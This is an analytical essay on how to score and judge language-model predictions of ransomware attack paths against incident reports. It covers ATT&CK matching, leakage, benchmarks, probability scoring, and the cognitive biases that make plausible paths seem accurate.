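
| What has to match | Predicted | In the report | Matches | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactic | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| Technique | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 67% |
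| Sub-technique | 20 | 12 | 3 | 15% | 25% |

The high tactic scores are weak evidence of a good prediction, because most ransomware attacks involve many of the same aims. There are only 15 tactics, so ten chosen at random would match 6 of the 9 on average. The sub-technique scores are stricter, and a model can lose points for missing a detail that could not be inferred from the announcement. The right level depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. For deciding which computers to examine, a sub-technique that specifies where Windows keeps the stolen passwords is much more useful than the tactic "Credential Access".

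Scores for order vary just as much. Suppose the report confirms five of the six steps in the model's path, but the attacker copied the data before spreading to other machines:

- Predicted: stolen login, remote access, spread, data theft, encryption
- Reported: stolen login, remote access, data theft, spread, encryption

The five steps form ten pairs, and nine are in the right order, which gives 90 percent. The longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both lists, allowing gaps, has four of the five steps, which gives 80 percent. But only one of the four direct transitions is correct, the one from stolen login to remote access, which gives 25 percent.

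Part of any order score is easy to get, because an attacker has to get in before doing anything else and ransomware groups usually encrypt files last. The analyst should therefore score a generic ransomware sequence in the same way for comparison. The analyst should also check that the incident report lists techniques in chronological order, since many reports list them by tactic.

The catalogue version can change the score even when the attack is the same. Suppose one of the eight matches is the intruder switching off the antivirus software. The model learned an older catalogue and labelled this step T1562, but the hospital's report uses version 20, where the label is T1685. A program that compares only the numbers finds 7 matches, so precision is 35 percent, recall is 58 percent and the model no longer scores higher than the baseline.

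The analyst should convert both lists to the same version, but this sometimes takes judgement. Elastic explains that T1685 replaced T1562 and two of its sub-techniques, while the remaining sub-techniques got new numbers. An old prediction of T1562 could therefore refer to any of several current entries. Tactic scores can change too, because a few techniques from the old Defense Evasion tactic moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation rather than to the two tactics that replaced it.

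### Hindsight in deciding what matches

An analyst who has read the report may be tempted to interpret the prediction generously. Suppose the model predicted that the attacker "obtains and uses an employee's password", and the intruder phoned the hospital's help desk, pretended to be a doctor and had the password reset. The label Valid Accounts fits, but a defender who read the prediction might have looked for phishing emails and ignored the help desk. If the analyst accepts three loose matches like this for other predictions, the model has 11 matches, and its precision rises to 55 percent and its recall to 92 percent.

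The best protection against biased scoring is to write the matching rules before the incident report appears. The rules should set the level of detail for a match, how to score a general prediction of a specific act, and whether one prediction can match two reported techniques. Someone who has not seen the prediction should then extract the techniques from the report. A person who has seen it may notice a vague sentence about "administrative tools" only because the model predicted Remote Services.

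A second person can mark the matches without knowing which lists came from the model. The lists should include the baseline and a prediction that the model wrote for a different victim, such as a bank. If the marker finds 8 matches for the hospital prediction and 7 for the bank prediction, either the marking is too loose or the model predicts much the same thing for every victim.

Hindsight also affects which questions people ask. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) examines tests in which researchers use news articles to write questions that somebody could supposedly have asked earlier. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked without knowing about the event. The paper gives a subjective estimate that over 90 percent of the questions in the dataset containing this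 question were too specific in this way.

Asking whether Capita's attackers would copy data with Rclone also reveals part of the answer. Researchers can add similar questions whose answer is no, but Paleka and colleagues found that these were often too specific as well. It is better to ask an open question, or the same list of questions about every incident.

### Whether the model has already read the answer

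A model can also score well because the incident report was in its training data or appeared in its web search results, which researchers call leakage. Paleka and colleagues studied leakage in forecasts of world events, but the same problems can arise when models predict attacks.

The usual precaution is to test a model only on events after its training cut-off, the date at which its developer says its knowledge ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that the training data may include later events. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 when the American and Chinese presidents had met that year, and it answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October. Even so, the example shows why an analyst can't rule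 out leakage by asking a model whether it knows about an incident. If the model correctly names the malware in an unpublished prediction test, the answer was probably in its training data, but a denial is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

The release date is safer because developers rarely change a model's weights after release. But they may still add recent facts to the instructions the model receives with every question.

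Web search can also show a model later information, even when the search excludes pages after a certain date, because a page can change while keeping its original date. For example, Microsoft's 2024 correction to its account of the Storm-0558 key theft is on a page dated 2023, so a model limited to pages from 2023 might still find it.

Search engines also rank old pages using newer information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Likewise, a search for the hospital's suppliers might put the one that was later blamed in the incident report at the top, even if every page in the results predates the attack.

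These remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use incidents after the stated training cut-off | Gives scores at once, often for many incidents | The date is unreliable, and web search can still leak answers |
| Use incidents first described after the model's release | The model can't have learned the new report in training | Earlier news may already have revealed part of the answer |
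| Seal a dated prediction before any report appears | Nobody can supply the answer or revise the prediction | The report may take years, or never appear |
| Build new private scenarios | No published answer exists | The result concerns an invented attack |

To seal a prediction, the analyst saves it in a file with the model's version, its instructions, the ATT&CK version and the matching rules, then publishes a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. When the report appears, the analyst releases the file, and anyone can check it against the hash. The analyst should also say in advance how many predictions are sealed, because otherwise someone could seal ten and release only the best.

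Paleka and colleagues regard waiting for the outcome of unresolved events as the gold standard for testing models, but too slow for routine use. The delay is a particular problem with attacks. Anyone who had sealed a prediction just after the Capita attack would have waited about two and a half years for the regulator's account, and the model would have been out of date by then.

Newly disclosed incidents are a useful compromise. A model released just before the regulator's account of the Capita attack could not have learned from that account in training, though it might have learned from what Capita and journalists had already written. The analyst should therefore give the baseline the same earlier information. For similar reasons, Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model improves on human forecasts it could have copied. For the hospital, the baseline would be the best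 explanation published by the date of the prediction.

Even when an incident is new, its inclusion in the test can help a model guess what happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she could not yet have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, were easy for this reason. Similarly, a model that knows a detailed report exists can infer that investigators found a lot of evidence, which makes some attacks more likely than others.

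Private scenarios avoid much of this. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether models can plan and carry out multistage attacks. Its designers study real incidents, turn the attackers' decisions and constraints into attack trees, and build new, unpublished networks. A model can't pass by remembering the layout, although it might recognise the general pattern of a famous attack. A high score shows that the model can find feasible paths, but not that it can tell which one a real attacker took.

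### What two benchmarks measure

Two large tests of models on attack sequences score the models' answers against known ones. *AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from 408 published threat reports. A system based on a language model extracted each attack's tactics, techniques and specific actions. GPT-4o then wrote questions about them and helped to filter out poor ones, leaving 6,249.

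The questions about tactics and techniques have four options. Those about procedures, the attacker's specific actions, require a yes or a no. In one setting the model receives only the question. In another it also receives a summary of the attack with the relevant stage removed, and in a third it receives related entries from ATT&CK. The best results in the first two settings, and those of three human experts on a sample, were:

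| Subject | Best model, question only | Best model, with the rest of the attack | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactic | 59% | 65% | 51% |
| Technique | 71% | 73% | 71% |
| Procedure | 69% | 72% | 64% |

Tactics were the hardest here, although matching by tactic makes the hospital prediction look better. One wrong option is always a tactic from the stage just before or after the correct one, so the model has to distinguish neighbouring stages. This is another reason to compare a score with the score from guessing on the same task.

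The results for procedures also show a bias towards answering yes. Without a summary, GPT-4o was right on 95 percent of the questions whose correct answer was yes and on 44 percent of the others. Ma and colleagues write that the summary helped every model with those other questions, but their figures show GPT-4o's accuracy on them falling to 27 percent. A model that tends to accept a suggested step is unreliable for checking whether the attacker took it.

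The setting with one stage removed is the closest to the hospital problem. It could show whether a model can suggest the missing first step of an attack whose later steps are public. However, the removed stage is always one that investigators were able to describe, so it may be easier to infer than stages that remain unknown. The reports are also public, so a model may have been trained on some of them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a gold standard for real attack sequences is "elusive", because reports vary in quality and experts reconstruct attacks differently. Their answer key therefore consists of what a language model extracted from the reports, and it may still contain some of that model's mistakes after filtering.

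AuditBench, from *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (June 2026), has a more reliable answer key. It contains 51 scenarios with computer logs, some of an attack and some of harmless activity. The researchers staged 25 scenarios and took the other 26 from a public dataset whose creators had documented their attacks. Five models searched the logs for signs of an attack, methods the attacker used to keep access, movement between machines and data theft.

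Precision and recall have their ordinary meaning here, because the researchers know what happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 7 of the 19 real instances of movement between machines in the public dataset, more than any other model, but it also reported 30 false ones. Its recall was 37 percent and its precision 19 percent. The paper gives its false-positive rate as 0.05 percent, which looks much better than its precision because the rate is measured against about 61,000 lines of log. GPT-5 reported only 3 false instances, but it found just 1 real one. It made no errors on data theft in the same dataset, though there were only two thefts to find.

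Both tests differ from the hospital problem in what the model has to work with:

| Task | What the model receives | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttackSeqBench | A question about a known attack, sometimes with a summary of its other stages | Published reports, processed by a language model |
| AuditBench | Logs from the period of a known attack, or of harmless activity | Records of staged attacks |
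| Hospital prediction | An announcement that ransomware encrypted files | A later report, if the hospital publishes one |

In AuditBench, the logs contain the evidence for the right answer, so a model that misses it has made a mistake. The hospital's announcement fits many different attacks, and even a perfect reasoner could not tell which one happened, so a low score on that case may reflect the lack of evidence more than poor reasoning. A high score in AuditBench shows that a model can read evidence, which does not help an analyst who has none. The same applies to the Korean emulation study, in which the models had the incident report.

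### The claim about Triton

An older model may have passed a much harder test. In their survey of research on ATT&CK, Roy and colleagues write that its developers confirmed that it "generated the actual attack sequence of Triton", malware discovered at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. If the model had produced that sequence without having seen it, this would be impressive evidence that it can predict real attacks.

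The original paper does not support this. In *Probabilistic Attack Sequence Generation and Execution Based on MITRE ATT&CK for ICS*, Choi, Yun and Min (2021) generated varied attack sequences to produce data for testing detection systems. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.) They used a hidden Markov model, which randomly picks a starting tactic, then a technique that serves it, and then the next tactic, with probabilities that depend only on the current tactic. It continues until it reaches the Impact tactic or has made 20 attempts. They calculated the probabilities from reports on Stuxnet, Triton, NotPetya and other attacks and malware.

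The researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to fit Triton so that it would generate a similar sequence. The model therefore contained information about the answer beforehand. Even so, they write that the generated and real sequences were "not identically equal", though the flow of tactics and the techniques within them were similar. The result shows that the model can imitate an attack after being fitted to it.

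They also calculated how likely the model was to produce two sequences. The one resembling Triton scored 2.616 × 10⁻⁹, and a random one scored zero. The first score is small mainly because it multiplies the probabilities of many steps. If the sequence had 20 steps, the score would correspond to an average probability of about 37 percent per step. The comparison with zero is also weak evidence. The model had generated the first sequence, so its score had to be above zero under the same probabilities. A random sequence scores zero if it contains even one transition to which the model assigns zero probability.

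A real attack could score zero for the same reason. Choi, Yun and Min calculated probabilities from all the incidents, and the Collection technique I/O Image has a probability of zero because it did not appear in the data. The model would therefore assign a probability of zero to any attack that used I/O Image for Collection. The small constant in the formula by Huff and colleagues prevents this.

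A fair test would fix the model's probabilities using data that excludes Triton, then calculate how likely the model was to produce Triton's real sequence. It would compare this result with a baseline based on how common each technique is, regardless of order, and repeat the process for each of the other incidents. The researchers would also have to relabel the attacks to use the current catalogue, because the 2021 paper used an early version with 81 industrial techniques and no sub-techniques, whereas MITRE now lists 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques.

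Choi, Yun and Min do not present their work as a forecast of unknown attacks, and acknowledge that the model can't accurately represent changing attack patterns. The stronger claim comes from the survey. Anyone relying on a claim that a model reproduced a real attack should check the original paper to see whether the developers used that attack to build the model.

### Scoring probabilities over many incidents

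The hospital list treats all 20 techniques as equally likely. A model could instead give each one a probability, such as 90 percent for remote-login tools and 30 percent for phishing. As with the experts' estimates at Baltic Cyber Shield, one incident isn't enough to test these probabilities.

A common measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score for one prediction is

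(p − y)²

The overall score is the average, and lower is better. Suppose 40 of 100 hospital attacks began with a stolen password. A baseline that says 40 percent every time scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A better model says 70 percent for 40 of the hospitals, 28 of which had a password stolen, and 20 percent for the other 60, 12 of which did. Its score is

(40 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.2 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.18

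The model's score is a quarter lower than the baseline's, which is a real improvement.

Both forecasters in this example are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their forecasts imply. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a model can tell one hospital from another. Paleka and colleagues show that a less useful forecast can even be better calibrated. If 100 cardinals are candidates for pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. The second forecast is worse calibrated, because one in five favourites won rather than one in ten, but it is more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

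Calibration also takes many incidents to measure. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance of a stolen password in each of 50 independent attacks, usually 29 to 41 of the attacks will involve one. An analyst can't replace the 50 attacks with 50 techniques from one attack, because techniques in the same attack depend on each other.

Brier scores for rare and common techniques need separate baselines. If 12 of 200 techniques appear in the hospital's report, a forecaster who gives every technique a 6 percent chance scores 0.056. That looks much better than the 0.25 for a coin toss, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish phishing from the most obscure technique. If the model's original list is read as giving 20 techniques a 100 percent chance and the other 180 no chance, it has 12 false predictions and 4 omissions. It scores 16/200, or 0.08, which is worse than the uninformative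 forecast. The model's ranking was useful, but its implied confidence was far too high.

The logarithmic score punishes overconfidence more severely:

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A higher log score is better. If the model assigned a 10 percent chance to a technique the attacker used, the score is −2.3. If it assigned 0.1 percent, the score is −6.9, and if it assigned zero, the score is minus infinity. The Brier scores for the first two cases are much closer together, at 0.81 and 0.998. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration, because each has weaknesses.

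A large number of incidents can still contain little independent evidence. Suppose several ransomware groups spend a year exploiting the same flaw in a popular remote-access product. A model that predicts every hospital was breached through this flaw may rank above one that allows for other routes that year. The higher-ranked model may simply have made one lucky guess that was counted many times. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new prediction dates for each.

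Incomplete reports also distort scores if the analyst counts every unreported technique as unused. Suppose attackers use a technique in 60 percent of incidents, but only half of the reports on those incidents mention it, so it appears in 30 percent of all reports. A model that gives the true figure of 60 percent gets a Brier score of 0.30, while one that says 30 percent gets a better score of 0.21. Choosing models by this score would favour those that predict what victims publish rather than what attackers do. The analyst can reduce the problem by scoring questions that nearly every report answers, such as whether the attacker took personal data, but these are seldom the questions the hospital most needs a model to answer.

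## Why a plausible path is taken for an accurate one

Most predicted attack paths never get a score. Someone at the hospital reads the path, finds that every step makes sense, and acts on it. Experiments suggest several reasons people do this. Some of the experiments tested security analysts, but most tested students, doctors or people answering quiz questions, so the results may not carry over fully to attack paths.

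### Detail that convinces

Suppose the model expands the hospital path into a story. The intruder bought a nurse's password from a criminal broker, logged in at night through the remote-access service, and copied patient records before encrypting them. This is easier to picture than "somebody got in and encrypted the files", but it can't be more probable, because every attack that fits the long version also fits the short one. For any two events A and B,

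P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The effect grows with the number of steps. As in the review panel example, if six independent steps are each 80 percent likely to be right, the whole path has a 26 percent chance of being right. The hospital has already confirmed the encryption, which leaves five uncertain steps and a chance of about 33 percent. Real steps are not independent. For example, an intruder with a stolen password is more likely to use the remote-access service, so the true chance may be higher. But it can't exceed 80 percent, and it reaches that only if the five steps are always right or wrong together.

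People often wrongly judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described a fictitious woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The study asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second description is a special case of the first, yet 85 percent chose it.

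Expertise did little to stop people from rating a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone. When doctors ordered a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91 percent ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one above the rare symptom alone.

The experiments most like an attack path asked for forecasts of events in 1983. Half of each group estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and the other half estimated the same outcome with a cause added:

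| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| 115 people at a forecasting congress, mostly professional analysts | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |

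The forecasters gave the longer scenario more than three times the probability of the shorter one. Adding a motive can have a similar effect. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Likewise, "the intruder deleted the backups so that the hospital would have to pay" may seem more likely than "the intruder deleted the backups".

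Part of the effect may come from language, because some people take "probable" to mean "believable". Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this explained everything. When they asked people which description of Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56 percent still chose the longer one. They acknowledged that they designed their problems to provoke errors, so these percentages don't show how often people make the mistake at work. Even if the cause is language, a manager at the hospital who takes "likely" to mean "believable" will still overestimate the path's probability.

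### General statements that feel specific

The technique labels in the hospital path have the opposite weakness, in that they fit many attacks. "Stolen login, spread, encryption" would fit the attack on Capita, for example, although that attack began with a malicious file and the attacker used an administrator's login only later. It would also fit an attack that entered the hospital through an unpatched server, if the intruder obtained a password afterwards.

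If each of the three statements holds in 90 percent of ransomware attacks, independently of the others, a prediction made without any knowledge of the victim would get all three right about 73 percent of the time. The analyst therefore needs the common-technique baseline before counting a match as evidence of skill.

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, showed how convincing such statements can be. He gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their interests. A week later he gave each student a personality sketch with the student's name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book. One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

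The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was about 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Forer argued that the statements may well have been true but could not be used to tell one student from another.

Although this finding is about personality, the hospital's staff would be in a similar position to the students. They might recognise "stolen login" because somebody's password had recently leaked, and "spread" because several departments had lost their files. Some security staff do notice the problem. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study with 25 practitioners, an analyst who had tried using language models to sort alerts called them "too generic" for his customers' particular systems.

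Both effects can make a path seem accurate, because its labels are easy to confirm and its details make it memorable. If an incident report confirmed the stolen login, the spread and the encryption, readers might start to believe the details about the nurse and the broker too. Forer saw a similar shift from partial agreement to general trust in one student, who accepted only 5 of the 13 statements but rated the questionnaire 4 out of 5 as a way of revealing personality.

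### Fluent explanations

Language models also explain their answers well, and people may treat a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a quiz question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

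In one set of experiments, people saw models' answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. For one of the models, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

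The models' internal probabilities did better, at about 75 to 78 percent. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if the wording matched those probabilities, so that a model wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People's judgements of the answers improved, but on the multiple-choice questions their own answers did not, because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better one. A reader of the hospital path may have the same difficulty, because an expression of doubt would warn them not to rely on the stolen password but would not reveal the unpatched server.

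Most of these participants had no specialist knowledge, and the models are several generations old, so the effect on security staff could be much larger or smaller. Newer experiments outside security had broadly similar results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users judged more of a model's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported using explanations 55.5 percent of the time when the AI was right and 48.1 percent when it was wrong. Some caught errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

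An explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing an AI's advice on shift plans. When explanations were shown, people looked more at them and less at the plan, although they did not accept the advice significantly more often. A hospital investigator could likewise spend an hour on the model's reasoning instead of checking the remote-access logs.

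Earlier research, as summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. An outside analyst, unlike the hospital's staff, can't check whether a login appears in the logs, so a better explanation mostly makes the path more persuasive to him.

### Security analysts and a model's advice

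The best evidence from security work comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Professional analysts each sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group of 52 worked without it.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. For example, he took a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, changed the agent's verdict to harmless, and attached the agent's explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The explanation was plausible but described a different email.

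| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the agent's advice | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly harmless: analyst missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly malicious: analyst also called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly harmless: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Correctly malicious: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |

Analysts who had the agent's advice were far more likely to miss an attack that the agent had cleared. The differences for emails that the agent called malicious were not statistically significant, and these analysts spent more time on the malicious emails, so they did not simply accept everything the agent said.

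Relying on the agent was also fairly reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that about 95 percent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, and 19 of the 20 such verdicts in each analyst's queue were right. The percentages in the table imply that analysts with the advice would classify about 17 of those 20 emails correctly, compared with about 13 for the control group. The advice raised overall accuracy but made the one serious error harder to catch.

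Some of the gap in missed attacks may come from the order of the emails. The control group saw them in random order, while the other group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the ones the agent had called malicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent, although a vendor has little reason to exaggerate this result.

In the hospital's case, the closest match to a wrongly cleared email is a route missing from the path. If the path begins with a stolen password and leaves out the unpatched server, investigators may feel that the server is less urgent. The hospital also has no figure like the 95 percent, because nobody knows how often the model's attack paths are right.

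The wording of advice may matter too. In a simulated security centre, Malamas and Koutras (*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, 2026) found that participants, not all of whom were professional analysts, accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones. They also report that early experience shaped trust for the rest of the session, and that an early error led to lasting suspicion. This second finding is harder to assess because they also write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear who avoided the early error.

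Security staff are often sceptical of AI when asked. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey of 536 IT and security professionals in which 63 percent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident output that turned out to be wrong. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), ten security experts rated a model's explanations at only about 3 out of 5 for usefulness. But people who are sceptical in general can still miss a particular error, and planting errors tests this better than a questionnaire does.

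### What a wrong path can cost

Suppose that, based on the evidence, there is a 45 percent chance that the intruder got in with a stolen password, a 35 percent chance that they used an unpatched server, and a 20 percent chance that they took some other route. The stolen password is the best single guess, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the hospital investigates only that route, it may reset every password and reconnect its systems while the server is still open to the intruder. Meanwhile, the server's logs may expire. Investigators of the Storm-0558 attack lost two days in a similar way, collecting phones and tablets to test a theory that proved wrong.

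The hospital may also spend money on the wrong step. Requiring a second proof of identity for remote access is a good measure, but it does nothing about an unpatched server. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, saw a related mistake when they gave security tasks to two groups of master's students. The group using a language model did better at easy tasks, such as recognising harmless emails. But when matching defences to threats, students in that group often chose redundancy, meaning spare systems that keep a service running, against long-running covert intrusions, where it offers little protection. The groups had only 11 and 10 students, so the result only illustrates the risk.

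People can also come to treat a guess as fact as they repeat it. The analyst writes that the intruder "may have used a stolen password", a summary for the hospital's board omits the "may", and a journalist quotes the summary. Automatic summaries add to this risk. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors. If another model finds the journalist's article through a web search and predicts a stolen password, the hospital appears to have two sources but has only the original guess.

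### When a plausible path is enough

Many uses of attack paths don't require the path to be accurate. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios, but they also write that scenarios can "stimulate the imagination" and establish that an outcome is feasible. An instructor who wants staff to practise responding to ransomware needs a path that works on the exercise network and gives them something to detect. The AEGIS scenarios met both needs without predicting any real attack.

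Brainstorming is also useful even when many of the answers are wrong. If the model lists 20 possible ways into the hospital and each takes half an hour to check, the staff spend ten hours, which is worthwhile if they find one open route they had overlooked. The hospital should close this route even if last year's intruder never used it, because the next intruder might.

For broad defence, the hospital can look for measures that help against many attack paths. Offline backups make it easier to recover from encryption whether the intruder used a stolen password or came in through the server, so the hospital can justify buying them without knowing which path the intruder took.

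Even for these uses, somebody has to check each path against the real network, because a path that only sounds feasible can send staff looking for a weakness that doesn't exist. The paths also need to vary, since 20 paths that all begin with a stolen password would leave the server unexamined. A hospital that can't afford every measure also needs to know which attacks are likely, and a list of feasible paths doesn't show that.

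### Making a path easier to doubt

People make the conjunction error less often when they are asked for estimates in a different way. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 percent of the students made it higher. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25 percent when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes.

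The analyst could use the same method for the hospital path. Of 100 ransomware attacks on hospitals, perhaps 40 began with a stolen password. In perhaps 25 of those 40, the intruder used the remote-access service, and in perhaps 15 of those 25, the intruder also sent data out over the control channel. The whole path can describe at most 15 of the 100 attacks. Counting this way should help, but nobody tested it on attack paths here, and other hints worked less well. For example, when Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still made the error.

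The analyst can also write down a path before reading the model's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The model should then produce rival paths, at least one of which does not start with a stolen password. The rivals should be about as long and detailed as the original, or readers may prefer the one that is told best. Readers should also leave some probability for "none of these", because all the model's paths may share the same false assumption.

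For each step, the analyst should then state the evidence, say whether the step is a fact or a guess, and name something that would count against it:

| Step | Evidence about this hospital | Status | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stolen login | None | Guess | Complete login records in which staff account for every session |
| 2. Remote access | None | Guess | Complete remote-access logs with no unexplained session |
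| 3. Exploration | None, but an intruder usually has to look around | Inference | Very little, because looking up accounts may leave no trace |
| 4. Spread | The announcement mentions "systems" | Inference | Proof that only one machine was affected |
| 5. Data theft | None | Guess | Complete traffic records with no unexplained transfer |
| 6. Encryption | The announcement | Reported fact | A correction from the hospital |

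The evidence has to be something a reader can check, such as a log entry or a sentence in the announcement. If the model fills that column with general reasons why hospitals are vulnerable, it only makes the explanation longer. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends showing evidence against a claim beside the claim, for example "80% likelihood of threat, but no prior lateral movement detected."

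The last column also shows which steps are worth testing. Almost nothing could disprove step 3, so finding it believable should add little confidence. Step 2 is more useful to test because it helps distinguish between the rival paths. Complete remote-access logs with no unexplained session would count heavily against the model's path and leave the unpatched server as a serious candidate.

A similar procedure has worked well for AI agents that sort security alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the system has to state its conclusion, and a judge reviews it in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing the alert. The share of attacks it missed fell from 40.4 to 3.1 percent. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The system could also retrieve the evidence needed to resolve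 each alert, whereas an outside analyst studying the hospital path can't retrieve the hospital's logs. An analyst who applies the same standard will have to leave the first five steps unconfirmed until the hospital releases those logs or an account based on them.
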